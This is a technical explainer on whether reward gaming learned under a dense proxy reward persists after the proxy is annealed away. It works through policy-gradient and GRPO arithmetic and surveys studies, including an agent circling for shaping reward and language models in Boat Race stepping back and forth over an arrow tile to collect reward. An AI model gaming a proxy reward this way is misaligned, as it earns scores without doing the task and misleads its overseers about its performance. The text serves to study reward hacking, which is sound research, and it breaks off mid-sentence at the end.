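# Does reward gaming persist after the proxy reward is annealed away?

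## What is an annealed proxy reward, and what would persistence look like?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule assigns a number called the reward to what it did, and an algorithm changes the system so that higher-scoring actions become more likely. In many tasks the reward that matters arrives only at the end, when a program or a person checks the result, and learning from so little feedback is slow. Designers therefore often add a second reward, called a *proxy*, for intermediate steps that usually go with success. A proxy is *dense* if the system can receive it at many steps. Some designers then *anneal* the proxy, which means lowering its weight over the course of training until only the correctness of the final result is rewarded.

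A well-known weakness of proxy rewards is that a system may find behaviour that earns the reward without serving the task, which researchers call gaming or reward hacking. Annealing removes the reward for that behaviour, but it may not remove the behaviour itself. Training changes a system in small steps from its current state, so a system that learned to game its proxy early on still has the habit when the last phase of training begins.

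### Policies, episodes and policy gradients

Training changes the *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the policy is usually a neural network. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The policy is the model itself, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an episode is the whole response. The reward is typically zero at every step until the response ends.

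A policy-gradient method runs the policy, scores the episodes and adjusts the network's parameters θ. In its simplest form the adjustment for one episode is

change in θ ∝ A × (sum over the episode's actions of the gradient of log π(action | situation))

where π is the policy and A, the *advantage*, measures how much better the episode did than a baseline such as the average attempt. A positive A makes the episode's actions more likely next time, a negative A makes them less likely, and an A of zero changes nothing. Only actions that the policy actually took enter the sum. If every attempt games, no clean attempt turns up for the method to reinforce.

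### Why designers add a proxy, and how they withdraw it

A *terminal reward*, given once at the end for the correctness of the result, measures nearly the right thing, but it is sparse. If a policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the other 999 episodes all score zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) cites OpenAI Five as an example of how much experience it can take to learn from sparse and delayed rewards. That system plays a video game and needed 180 years' worth of play for each day of training. Giving the proxy reward only in episodes that end in success does not solve this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, points out that at the start, when every attempt fails, this gate sets all the step rewards to zero, so the policy again has only zeros to learn from.

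So the proxy usually pays in failed episodes too, and the training reward for an episode becomes

R = R_terminal + λ(t) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where r₁ to r_T are the proxy rewards at the T steps of the episode and λ(t) is the *proxy weight* after t training updates. Write λ₀ for the initial weight, t₁ and t₂ for the updates at which the decay begins and ends, and u = (t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁) for the fraction of the decay completed. The common schedules are then:

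- step: λ = λ₀ until t₁, and 0 from then on
- linear: λ = λ₀ × (1 − u)
- cubic, in one form: λ = λ₀ × (1 − u)³

*From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) keeps the proxy reward's weight, λ, at 0 during a warm-up, ramps it up to 1, holds it there, and then lowers it linearly. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a language model to edit film trailers. They held λ at 0.5 for 20 updates, lowered it to zero along a cubic curve by update 30, and ran the last 20 updates on the outcome reward alone. Halfway through a decay from 0.5, a linear schedule still has λ at 0.25, while this cubic one has it at about 0.06. *PhysEDA* (2026), on chip design, prefers half a cosine wave because it stays nearly flat for the first quarter and doesn't stop abruptly at the end.

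### The bicycle that rode in circles

The standard example of a gamed proxy comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward whenever it approached the goal and losing none when it moved away.

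Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on this problem, reduces it to a few numbers. A cyclist moves along a short row of positions. Every move costs 1, reaching the goal pays 100, and a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move in the right direction. One move forward now earns 2 and one move back costs 1, so each forward-and-back loop nets 1. After a little over a hundred loops the cyclist has collected more than the goal would ever pay. (Potential-based shaping, which takes back the bonus when progress is undone, closes this loophole.)

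Annealing lowers the proxy weight λ on the bonus, so a loop now earns 3λ − 2. That is 1 at λ = 1, 0 at λ = 2/3, and −0.5 at λ = 0.5. Riding in circles therefore reduces the total reward once λ falls below 2/3, well before it reaches zero. But the learner does not switch to the best policy as soon as the rewards change. It starts from the policy it has learned so far and improves it only if its own attempts include something that scores higher.

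The published guarantees for annealing concern the optimal policy and don't determine how much gaming a neural network will still show after a finite number of further updates. *From Connectivity to Rewards* justifies annealing on the grounds that the dense reward alters the optimal policy, so phasing it out realigns training with the original task. Behboudian and colleagues guarantee that their method ends at the optimal policy even with bad advice, but it lowers the weight of a bias on action selection and leaves the reward unchanged. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) applies that idea to a weight on added reward, which reaches zero halfway through training, and notes that the method preserves the optimal policy, in theory, only from that point.

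Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define this mismatch formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if one policy has a higher expected return than another under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. In their example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms at one point each but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Annealing can correct this kind of mismatch because the fault lies in the part of the reward that λ multiplies, but it cannot fix flaws in the terminal reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scoring rules from environments with bugs or missing constraints. An agent that exploits a bug in the final checker keeps collecting the terminal reward at any λ.

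### How group-relative training scores a gamed attempt

Much current work on language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. For attempt i in a group,

A_i = (R_i − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ is the mean reward of the group, σ is its sample standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take four attempts at one problem. One attempt is correct. Another is wrong but repeats a step that the proxy rewards, and so collects four proxy points where the others collect one.

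| Attempt | Terminal reward | Proxy sum | R at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 0.5 | Advantage at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.50 | +1.50 |
| Wrong, gamed | 0 | 4 | 2.0 | +1.17 | −0.50 |
| Wrong, honest | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.83 | −0.50 |
| Wrong, honest | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.83 | −0.50 |

At λ = 0.5 the method reinforces the gamed attempt more than twice as strongly as the correct one. At λ = 0 it discourages the gamed attempt, but no more than it discourages the two honest failures. The terminal reward discourages gaming only to the extent that gaming coincides with a wrong result and some other attempt in the group does better.

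The λ at which gaming loses its positive advantage depends on how the proxy is combined with the outcome reward. In this example, the proxy is added before normalization, and gaming has a positive advantage as long as λ is above 1/9. Zhao and colleagues instead normalize the outcome and the proxy separately, then add λ times the proxy advantage to the outcome advantage. If each attempt in the table had a single scored turn, their rule would give the gamed attempt an advantage of −0.5 + 1.5λ, which is negative below 1/3. The same λ can therefore affect gaming differently in different experiments, and gaming can lose its advantage before λ reaches zero.

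### Five forms of persistence

To test whether gaming persists after the proxy reward is removed, an experimenter needs a measure of gaming that does not depend on λ. The experimenter can still compute the proxy without adding it to the reward. *GRACE-DS* (2026), a test environment for data-science agents, looks for intermediate rewards that rise while quality on hidden tests falls. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), on web agents, computes the share of failures among episodes whose progress score exceeds 0.8. That share also includes attempts that fail at the last step without any gaming, so it is useful to count suspicious behaviour directly as well, such as repeated tool calls or form fields filled in again and again.

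With such a gaming rate in hand, "persistence" splits into several things that call for different measurements.

- *Lag* is gaming that continues for a while after the change of reward and then fades. Detecting it takes the gaming rate at many checkpoints, from the moment gaming stops paying, and a count of the updates until the rate has fallen by half or to some other mark.
- *Lock-in* is gaming that does not fade because training gives no usable signal against it. A flat curve is not enough to establish it, as a very slow lag looks flat too. The experimenter also has to log the signal: how often does a group contain both gamed and clean attempts, and how often do the clean ones get the higher advantage? A flat gaming rate together with a share near zero points to lock-in.
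- *Residue* is the part of a proxy-trained habit that remains at the end because it costs little or nothing. A redundant check before a correct answer would qualify. The test is to cut the behaviour out of finished episodes and score them again: if the terminal reward hardly moves, the policy had next to nothing to gain by stopping.
- *Fast relearning* is gaming that has vanished from behaviour but returns sooner than it was first learned when it pays again. No amount of watching the annealed policy will reveal it. The experimenter has to switch the proxy back on and compare the number of updates until gaming returns with the number that a policy without that history needs.
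- *Spillover* is gaming, or related misconduct, in tasks where it was never rewarded. Its measurement uses separate tasks with loopholes of their own, before and after the annealing, and the same tasks given to a policy that never trained on the proxy.

One policy can show several of these at once, such as a lag in one behaviour and a residue in another. These terms describe what happens without identifying the cause. For example, a lag might be lengthened by a small learning rate or by primacy bias, the tendency of a learner to rely on early experience and neglect useful later evidence.

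### The comparisons a fair test needs

If a single annealed run ends with some gaming, this is weak evidence of persistence, because the policy may have learned the same behaviour without any proxy. The annealed run should therefore be compared with a run on the terminal reward alone, with the same starting model, tasks and number of updates. Only gaming above the rate in that terminal-reward run can be attributed to the proxy. A run with the proxy weight fixed throughout is also needed, to show that the proxy can be gamed in this setting and that the policy learns to game it in the time available. If the fixed-weight run never games the proxy, there is no reason to think the annealed run learned any gaming that could persist.

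Zhao and colleagues ran both comparisons, with λ fixed at 0.5 in the second, and scored the final checkpoint of every run on the same 81 validation tasks. This design can show which reward produces the better editor after 50 updates. To test for unlearning, it also needs a snapshot of the annealed policy at the update when λ reaches zero.

A hypothetical example shows why the snapshot at update 30 is needed. Suppose that after 50 updates the fixed-weight policy games in 60% of episodes and the annealed policy in 10%. The annealed policy may have gamed in 40% of episodes at update 30 and then unlearned most of that behavior. Or it may have gamed in 10% at update 30 and stayed there, while the fixed-weight policy, still earning the proxy reward, rose from 10% to 60%. In the second case, annealing prevented further learning of gaming but didn't reverse any of it. Both histories end with the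 same numbers, so we need the snapshot to tell them apart. If the terminal-only run games in 2% of episodes, the second history also leaves 8 percentage points of gaming that 20 updates on the correct reward did not remove.

Even a snapshot at λ = 0 can miss some of the change, because gaming may stop increasing the total reward while λ is still positive, and the policy can then lose part of the habit during the decay. An experimenter who starts measuring at λ = 0 would therefore underestimate how much training reduced gaming. Another snapshot at the start of the decay solves this. A better method, though it takes more computation, is to copy the policy at that point and continue training one copy with the proxy and the other without it, so that the copies start with the same habit and differ only in how they are rewarded afterwards.

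## How long does a gaming habit take to unlearn under exact gradients?

A policy that has learned to game needs time to stop, even without a neural network or sampling noise. The policy-gradient rule itself determines how long this takes. A model with one situation and two actions, honest and gaming, is small enough to solve by hand. It uses *exact* gradients, meaning that each update averages over all the actions the policy might take, weighted by their probabilities, instead of relying on sampled actions.

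### Two actions and an accumulated gap

The calculation that follows is original, not a published result, but it starts from a standard formula. A *softmax* policy keeps a score θ, called a logit, for each action and makes the action's probability proportional to e^θ. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact change in the score of action a as

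change in θ(a) = η × π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where η is the learning rate, r(a) the reward for the action and r̄ the average reward under the current policy.

Suppose honesty earns d more terminal reward than gaming, and gaming earns g more proxy reward than honesty. Honesty's lead in total reward is then

Δ(t) = d − λ(t) × g

With two actions, the honest reward lies π_G Δ above the average and the gaming reward lies π_H Δ below it. One update therefore raises the honest score by η π_H π_G Δ and lowers the gaming score by the same amount. The difference between the two scores, x, is the log-odds of honesty over gaming, and it changes at the rate

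dx/dt = 2η π_H π_G Δ(t)

The product π_H π_G slows learning whenever one action dominates. Written in terms of x it equals 1/(2 + 2 cosh x). Dividing by it and integrating from even odds (x = 0) at the start gives

2x + 2 sinh x = 2η ∫ Δ dt

The left side grows with x and equals zero only at x = 0. So the policy returns to even odds exactly when the accumulated gap on the right returns to zero.

With d = 0.5, g = 1 and η = 0.1, each step adds −0.5 to the accumulated gap while λ = 1. After 1,000 steps the total is −500, so x is about −4.5 and the probability of honesty is 1.1%. How x changes after that depends on the schedule for λ.

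| Schedule for λ | Lowest probability of honesty | Honesty when λ reaches 0 | Even odds at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for 1,000 steps, then 0 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2,000 |
| 1 for 1,000 steps, then cubic decay over 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 2,500 |
| 1 for 1,000 steps, then linear decay over 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3,000 |
| Linear decay from step 0 to step 1,000 | 5.0% | 50% | 1,000 |

In the third row, gaming still earns more reward than honesty until λ falls to 0.5. The first half of the decay therefore strengthens the habit, and the second half only undoes that, so the policy is as likely to game at the end of the decay as at the start. Starting the same decay at step 0 gives a far better result because it avoids the 1,000 steps of training at full proxy weight.

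The recovery is also uneven. In the 500 steps after the abrupt switch, the gaming rate falls only from 98.9% to 97.7%, and after 900 steps it is still 86.5%. It then drops to 13.5% over the next 200 steps. A measurement taken halfway through the recovery would therefore look like lock-in.

A larger constant learning rate does not make the policy reach even odds sooner, because it speeds up learning and unlearning the habit by the same factor. At η = 1, honesty falls to about 0.1%, and the policy still reaches even odds at step 2,000. The size of the terminal advantage, d, matters much more. After an abrupt switch, recovery takes (g − d)/d times as long as the proxy phase. With d = 0.5 that factor is 1, but with d = 0.1 it is 9, so 1,000 steps of proxy reward take 9,000 steps to undo.

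GRPO changes this arithmetic because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If each action has a fixed reward and the group is very large, that standard deviation is |Δ| √(π_H π_G). The size of the gap cancels and only its sign remains:

2 sinh(x/2) = η × (steps on which honesty pays more − steps on which gaming pays more)

The abrupt and linear schedules in the table still reach even odds at the same steps, and a small d no longer prolongs the recovery. But the gaming habit becomes much stronger. After the first 1,000 steps, the probability of an honest attempt is about 1 in 10,000, so a real group of 16 attempts would almost never contain one. The exact gradient is then a poor guide to what training does, and this sampling problem needs separate treatment.

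Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022) proved a closely related result in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They train a policy for n updates with the first of two actions worth 1 and the second worth 0, then swap the values and count the updates until the first action is no more probable than at the start. Policy gradient needs at least n further updates. Their proof assumes exact values, a separate parameter for each action, and a gradient that shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the minimum rises to 3n − 4√n + 1, or about 2,875 updates to undo 1,000, because the updates that teach the habit are larger than the ones that undo it.

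They also analyse a faster rule, which treats the currently best action as the right answer to a classification problem. Its push on that action is proportional to 1 − π(a), so it is strongest when the policy gives the action the least probability. At η = 0.1 the rule needs at most 55 updates to undo 1,000. However, it doesn't account for how much better the best action is, and it becomes biased if it uses single noisy samples.

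For annealing, the two-action model predicts lag without lock-in. As long as d is positive, the accumulated gap keeps rising once the proxy is gone and must eventually cross zero. (If d is zero the habit costs nothing and the gradient leaves it alone.)

### How a third action deepens the habit

Real policies have more than two options, and bad alternatives can make gaming look good. Suppose the proxy has gone and three actions remain: an honest attempt, a gamed attempt that is sometimes correct by luck, and some other behaviour that always fails. The average reward is 0.2857, and the exact update (before multiplying by η) is:

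| Action | Probability | Terminal reward | Reward minus average | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.001 | 1 | +0.7143 | +0.0007 |
| Gaming | 0.949 | 0.3 | +0.0143 | +0.0136 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0 | −0.2857 | −0.0143 |

Gaming is slightly better than average, but it has almost all the probability, so its score rises 19 times as fast as the honest score. Probabilities depend on relative scores, so honesty's probability falls by about 0.11% of its value per step at η = 0.1. The policy moves away from the best action even though the terminal reward is correct and the gradient is exact.

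In an approximate solution of the equations with η = 0.1, the probability of honesty falls for roughly 14,000 steps, to about 0.03%, and matches that of gaming only after about 55,000. Without the third action, a policy that starts at 0.1% honesty would need about 7,200 steps for the two to become equally likely. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this mechanism self-trapping: actions worse than the policy's most probable action pull the average reward below that action's reward, so it has a positive advantage and becomes even more probable.

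For three actions with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃, Mei and colleagues prove when the decline ends. The best action reaches its lowest probability no later than the moment when

π₁/π₃ ≥ (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

In the example, the threshold is 0.21 and the ratio starts at 0.02. Under the same rule, the threshold rises without limit as r₂ approaches r₁, which is why a gamed strategy that often succeeds is hard to leave.

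Small differences in the starting policy can greatly change how long training takes. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, Mei and colleagues compared two starting policies that both give the worst action a probability of 0.94. Training converges quickly when the best action starts at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, but when those two probabilities are swapped, Mei and Osband report that ordinary policy gradient needs over 7,000 iterations to escape.

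### What the convergence theorems guarantee

All of this is compatible with a proof that policy gradient eventually finds the best policy. Mei and colleagues assume exact gradients, a separate score for every action in every state, and rewards between 0 and 1. In the single-state case with one best action and η = 2/5, the policy's shortfall from the best possible reward after t updates is at most

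5 / (c² t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. They show that c is always above zero, which rules out permanent lock-in under these assumptions. But the bound is useless as a timetable. In the three-action example c is about 0.0003, and the bound guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after some 600 million updates. The policy itself reaches even odds between honesty and gaming after about 14,000 at that learning rate.

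A lower bound is more informative about lag. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, compare the neighbourhood of a nearly deterministic, suboptimal policy to a gravity well that first attracts the learner and then slows its departure. Their theorem again concerns one state and exact gradients. For any learning rate up to 1 there is a starting policy from which the shortfall stays at or above 0.9Δ until at least

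t₀ = C / (Δ × π(a*))

Here Δ is the reward gap between the best action a* and the second best, π(a*) is the starting probability of a*, and C is a positive constant. The two-action formula scales the same way. If the honest action starts at a small probability p, the policy takes about 1/(2ηdp) steps to reach the point where it chooses that action half the time, so a starting probability ten times smaller makes this take about ten times as long.

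Mei and colleagues also ran 20 random six-action problems with exact gradients for 30,000 steps. Some runs converged quickly, while others stayed near a suboptimal action and took many orders of magnitude longer. There was no sampling error and the rewards never changed, so the delay came only from the shape of the softmax gradient.

Because the theorem assumes an unchanging reward, it applies most directly to the last phase of training, starting from the policy at the moment λ reaches zero. *Demystify the Gravity Well in the Optimization Landscape (Student Abstract)* (Dou, Bao and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for rewards that vary over time. Its conditions keep the same action at least as good as all the others throughout, so the result does not cover a decay during which gaming earns more reward at first and honesty earns more later.

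Long tasks can be far worse, because the value of an early decision depends on what the policy does later. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a chain of states in which this dependence makes the learning time explode. No state has more than three actions, the policy starts out uniform, training starts equally often from every state and the gradients are exact. Future rewards count less by a factor γ per step, with γ above 0.96. The proof also needs a learning rate below (1 − γ)²/5 and a number of states |S| that is at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶. Reaching an average shortfall of 0.07 then takes at least

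(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In the proof, each main state needs at least about the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places before it in the chain. Leaving constants aside, a million updates at one state become a billion two states later.

Li and colleagues prove only that such a task exists, and ordinary tasks may not resemble it. The same caution applies to a thought experiment by Laroche and Tachet des Combes, in which each decision gets a correct target only after the next one has flipped. Policy gradient needs at least 2^(k−1) updates for k decisions, or 512 for ten. Laroche and Tachet des Combes concede that the set-up requires rewards that grow just as steeply and that it exaggerates the problem. But in their simulations, policy gradient was also much slower than the classification-style rule on a simpler chain, where the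 agent could leave early for 80% of the value of walking to the end.

### From exact gradients to sampled ones

In practice a learner estimates the gradient from the actions it takes. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, asked when this sampling turns a delay into permanent failure. They suppose the learner draws the same action a at every update and ask how fast the remaining probability, 1 − π(a), shrinks. If it shrinks like 1/t^α over t updates, the algorithm's *committal rate* is α. An algorithm finds the best action with certainty only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action.

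Two invented sequences show why 1 is the boundary. If the chance of trying something else is 1/2 on the first update, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the probability of not having tried anything else after T updates is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero. If the chance instead halves each time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, the probability of never trying anything else is about 29%, even if training never ends.

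Softmax policy gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1, and Mei and colleagues show that it converges in probability to the best policy. Natural policy gradient, which rescales the update so that rare actions don't learn more slowly, has an infinite committal rate. It converges exponentially fast with exact gradients, but with sampled gradients it has a positive probability of settling permanently on a worse action. So a method that shortens the lag under exact gradients can create lock-in under sampling. Mei and colleagues describe TRPO and PPO, which are widely used, as based on natural policy gradient.

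The theorem assumes positive, noise-free rewards and a learner that samples from its own current policy. The failing version of natural policy gradient also has no baseline, so it raises the score of every action it tries, including bad ones. GRPO's group-mean baseline prevents this, but the policy still doesn't learn to stop gaming from a group of attempts with identical rewards.

### Removing the push from bad alternatives

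If failures by third actions reinforce gaming, one remedy is to reduce their influence on the update. The Delightful Policy Gradient, which Mei and Osband analyse, multiplies each action's term by a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = sigmoid(advantage × surprisal / temperature)

An action's surprisal is −log π(a), so rare actions have high surprisal. The rule gives a rare success a weight near 1 and a rare failure a weight near 0. At a temperature of zero, it drops every action with a negative advantage.

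In the three-action example, the zero-temperature rule removes the term for the failing behaviour. The honest score then rises by 0.00070 per unit of learning rate, and the gaming score by 0.00001. Under the ordinary gradient, the gaming score rises 19 times as fast as the honest score.

Mei and Osband prove that the rule reaches the best policy, with exact gradients and a separate score for each action in each state. For the zero-temperature rule in the single-state case they also bound the escape time. Let j be the favoured but suboptimal action and ε₀ the starting probability of everything else. If there are K actions and the best one has at least ε₀/K, then within

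(4K / (Δ ε₀)) × log(π(j) / π(a*))

units of time the best action draws level with j or the policy leaves the region to which the proof applies. Here Δ is the best action's lead over j.

Mei and Osband call this an exponential improvement because of the logarithm. But the bound still grows as the policy approaches pure gaming, because ε₀ is in the denominator. The theorem also doesn't cover the three-action example, where the honest action has a probability of only 0.001, below ε₀/K = 0.017.

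The trap does not vanish completely either. Under Mei and Osband's condition, it remains where the best action's probability is small compared with the squares of the other rare probabilities. This region is a thin wedge with positive area, although they write that it has measure zero. If the probability of honesty in the example is lowered from 0.001 to 0.0003 and that of the failing behaviour stays at 0.05, the gaming score again rises more than twice as fast as the honest one under the zero-temperature rule.

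The zero-temperature rule can also fail when states share parameters. In a counterexample by Mei and Osband, one parameter sets the probability p of the same action in two equally common states. The action earns 10 in one state and −100 in the other, so the best shared policy never takes it. Ordinary policy gradient drives p to zero. The zero-temperature rule does not account for the large loss and settles at p = 1/11, for an average reward of about −4.1 instead of 0.

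They also tested a neural network trained first on the wrong target, which is closer to an annealed proxy. The network had two hidden layers and classified images of handwritten digits. They pretrained it for between 1 and 10,000 steps to give the same wrong digit for every image, then trained it for 10,000 steps with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. They ran each combination of method and pretraining length 100 times. The final error rose steadily with pretraining length under ordinary policy gradient but stayed flat under the Delightful gradient at a temperature of 1.

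This result was measured after the target changed, but the wrong habit came from supervised training on false labels, not from a proxy reward. The final error also doesn't show whether the ordinary learner would have caught up with more steps. Self-trapping may explain its slower recovery, but the network may also have lost some of its ability to learn during the training on false labels (plasticity loss).

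## When does the terminal reward give no push against gaming?

If honest behaviour earns any more terminal reward than gaming, exact gradients eventually push the policy back towards honesty. Training on sampled attempts can lose that push in two ways. The policy may never produce an honest attempt, so no attempt scores better than the gamed ones. Or honest attempts may appear but score hardly any better than gamed ones.

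### When no honest attempt turns up

Suppose an honest attempt always succeeds, a gamed one always fails, and after the proxy phase the policy makes an honest attempt with probability 0.001. GRPO samples eight attempts at a task. The probability that all eight are gamed is 0.999⁸, or 99.2%. In that case, every terminal reward is 0, so the group provides no learning signal.

Most of the remaining 0.8% of groups contain exactly one success. The group mean is then 1/8, and the success exceeds it by 0.875. GRPO divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, 0.354, which raises the success's advantage to 2.47. This makes the rare useful update almost three times as large, but no more frequent. The table gives the average push for this two-action case, meaning the expected rise in the honest score per unit of learning rate.

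| Probability of honesty | Groups of eight with a success | Push, not divided by spread | Push, divided by spread | Push, divided, in a huge group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 0.079 | 0.196 | 0.300 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 0.0087 | 0.024 | 0.099 |
| 0.1% | 0.80% | 0.00087 | 0.0025 | 0.032 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.000087 | 0.00025 | 0.010 |

In a very large group, the push against gaming falls only about threefold each time honesty becomes ten times rarer. In groups of eight, the push soon becomes proportional to the probability of honesty, with or without the division, so it falls tenfold.

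Whether this is lag or lock-in depends on the training budget. With 64 groups per update, a policy that is honest once in a thousand attempts produces a useful group about every second update, which is slow but workable. If it is honest once in a million attempts, it produces one about every 2,000 updates, so a run of a few hundred updates will probably never produce one.

Most groups can have non-zero advantages even when the terminal reward gives no usable signal against gaming. If gaming reaches the right answer 30% of the time, 94% of all-gamed groups of eight contain both successes and failures, so their advantages are not zero. But those advantages only separate gaming that succeeded from gaming that failed, and in the two-action model their effects on the gaming score cancel exactly.

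Groups without any signal are common even where nobody has trained a policy to game. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It Matters*, sampled four attempts per task from a language model that works in a computer terminal. In 61% of 1,376 groups, all four attempts had the same result, including groups where all four succeeded. Some training methods, such as DAPO, discard these groups and sample more. This keeps the batch full of useful comparisons, but if each attempt has a 0.001 probability of being honest, it takes about 125 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to find one such comparison.

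### Counting the groups that succeed

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many useful groups a policy needs before it abandons an established habit. It used a puzzle world simple enough to compute the right decision exactly. An agent has to remove an obstacle, such as a locked chest, and has two tools. The default tool, a key, normally works 80% of the time. In a small share of games, the rule has changed so that the key never works and the other tool, a hammer, does. A failed key looks the same in both kinds of game.

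In the main setting, the rule changes in 5% of games. If the key fails once, the probability that the rule has changed rises to 21%, and a second failure raises it to 57%. Switching to the hammer is better once this probability exceeds 44%, so the best policy is to try the key twice and then pick up the hammer.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million scripted games. They varied how often the games showed the timely switch, from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000 of the decisions made after two failures. They then ran GRPO with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time, without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards or penalizing divergence from the starting model. A standard run had 200 updates of 512 attempts each.

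When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned it, and the same number did with groups of 16. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did. At those levels, training lowered the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works. Of 210 runs across all levels of rarity, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine tested rules, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some.

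Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that one number, calculated before training, predicts which runs succeed. Let q_i be the probability that a single attempt at problem i switches in time and wins, N the group size and r the number of times the run presents each problem. The expected number of successful groups is

D = Σ r × (1 − (1 − q_i)^N)

A run had a 50% chance of learning the switch with about 35 expected successful groups, a 10% chance with 10, and a 90% chance with 80. The number of winning attempts is a weaker predictor of learning, because a second winner in the same group adds little. With the same 102,400 attempts in groups of 256, only 1 run in 10 learned the switch.

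The formula also implies that some runs that appear locked in just need more training. For a switch with a frequency of 1 in 232, every run with the standard training budget failed, but 15 of 20 succeeded with four to eight times that budget. The formula had predicted 15.1 successes. For a switch ten times rarer, it predicts that a run needs about 40 times the standard budget for a 50% chance of success.

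If 0.8% of groups are useful, as with the gaming policy above, 35 successes would take about 4,400 groups, or 35,000 attempts. This is only an illustration, because the threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe. Lower learning rates or a plainer optimizer raised the threshold two- to threefold. The largest model had 85 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The habit also came from pre-training, and the reward was correct throughout, so the experiment bears on annealing only by analogy. The analogy fits best where gaming often leads to a correct result, because the key also earned reward in most games.

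In the runs that succeeded, the agent learned to switch even for rules on which it had hardly ever tried switching. In one run, the agent never used the hammer for one of the rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Honest attempts at some tasks might therefore be enough to correct gaming at others, if the tasks share a skill. Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance, so one annealed run that keeps gaming is weak evidence that the next one will.

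### The boat that never completes a lap

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) observed that the honest strategy was missing in a task with a proxy reward. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments, into text that a language model can read. In Boat Race, the agent should drive laps around a track, and it collects reward whenever it crosses an arrow tile in the right direction. It can collect the same reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. A score hidden from the agent measures its actual progress around the track.

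The language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, scored poorly on both measures before training. Çağatan and Zhao then trained them with GRPO in groups of four. At 7 and 14 billion parameters the observed reward converged to about +22 while the hidden reward ended near 0, against roughly +50 for driving laps. The models had found the back-and-forth trick at once, and they never sampled the lap-driving policy. (The 14-billion run had not fully converged when the budget ran out.)

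Laps may also have earned little more visible reward than the trick. A much larger model that drove laps without any training in this environment scored 48 on the hidden measure but only 24 on the visible reward, about as much as the trick earns. So Boat Race probably combines both obstacles, since the policy does not try laps and would gain little visible reward if it did.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, though not all of them in Boat Race. One was GiGPO, which assigns credit more finely by comparing different actions taken from the same position. They report results for it in two other environments, Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation, where it changed nothing, since the comparison can't favor the better action if no attempt takes it. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, did not help at a coefficient of 0.01 in any environment where training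 had gone wrong, and at 0.1 the models produced incoherent text. A prompt that encouraged exploration in Absent Supervisor delayed the unsafe shortcut but did not prevent it.

The proxy reward stayed in place throughout, so Çağatan and Zhao didn't test whether the trick would persist without it, and we can only infer what would happen. If training switched to a reward for each completed lap, a group of four back-and-forth attempts would score 0, 0, 0, 0, and these equal scores would not push the policy to change. A reward for partial progress might break the tie if some attempts got further round the track than others.

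### Would exact gradients rescue a rare honest attempt?

Sampling is not the whole difficulty. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that reward errors on improbable outputs barely alter training, even if the gradient includes every output. They consider a softmax policy with one prompt and two rewards that differ only on a set of outputs Z. The two trained policies stay within a distance ε of each other up to training time T if the starting probability of Z is at most

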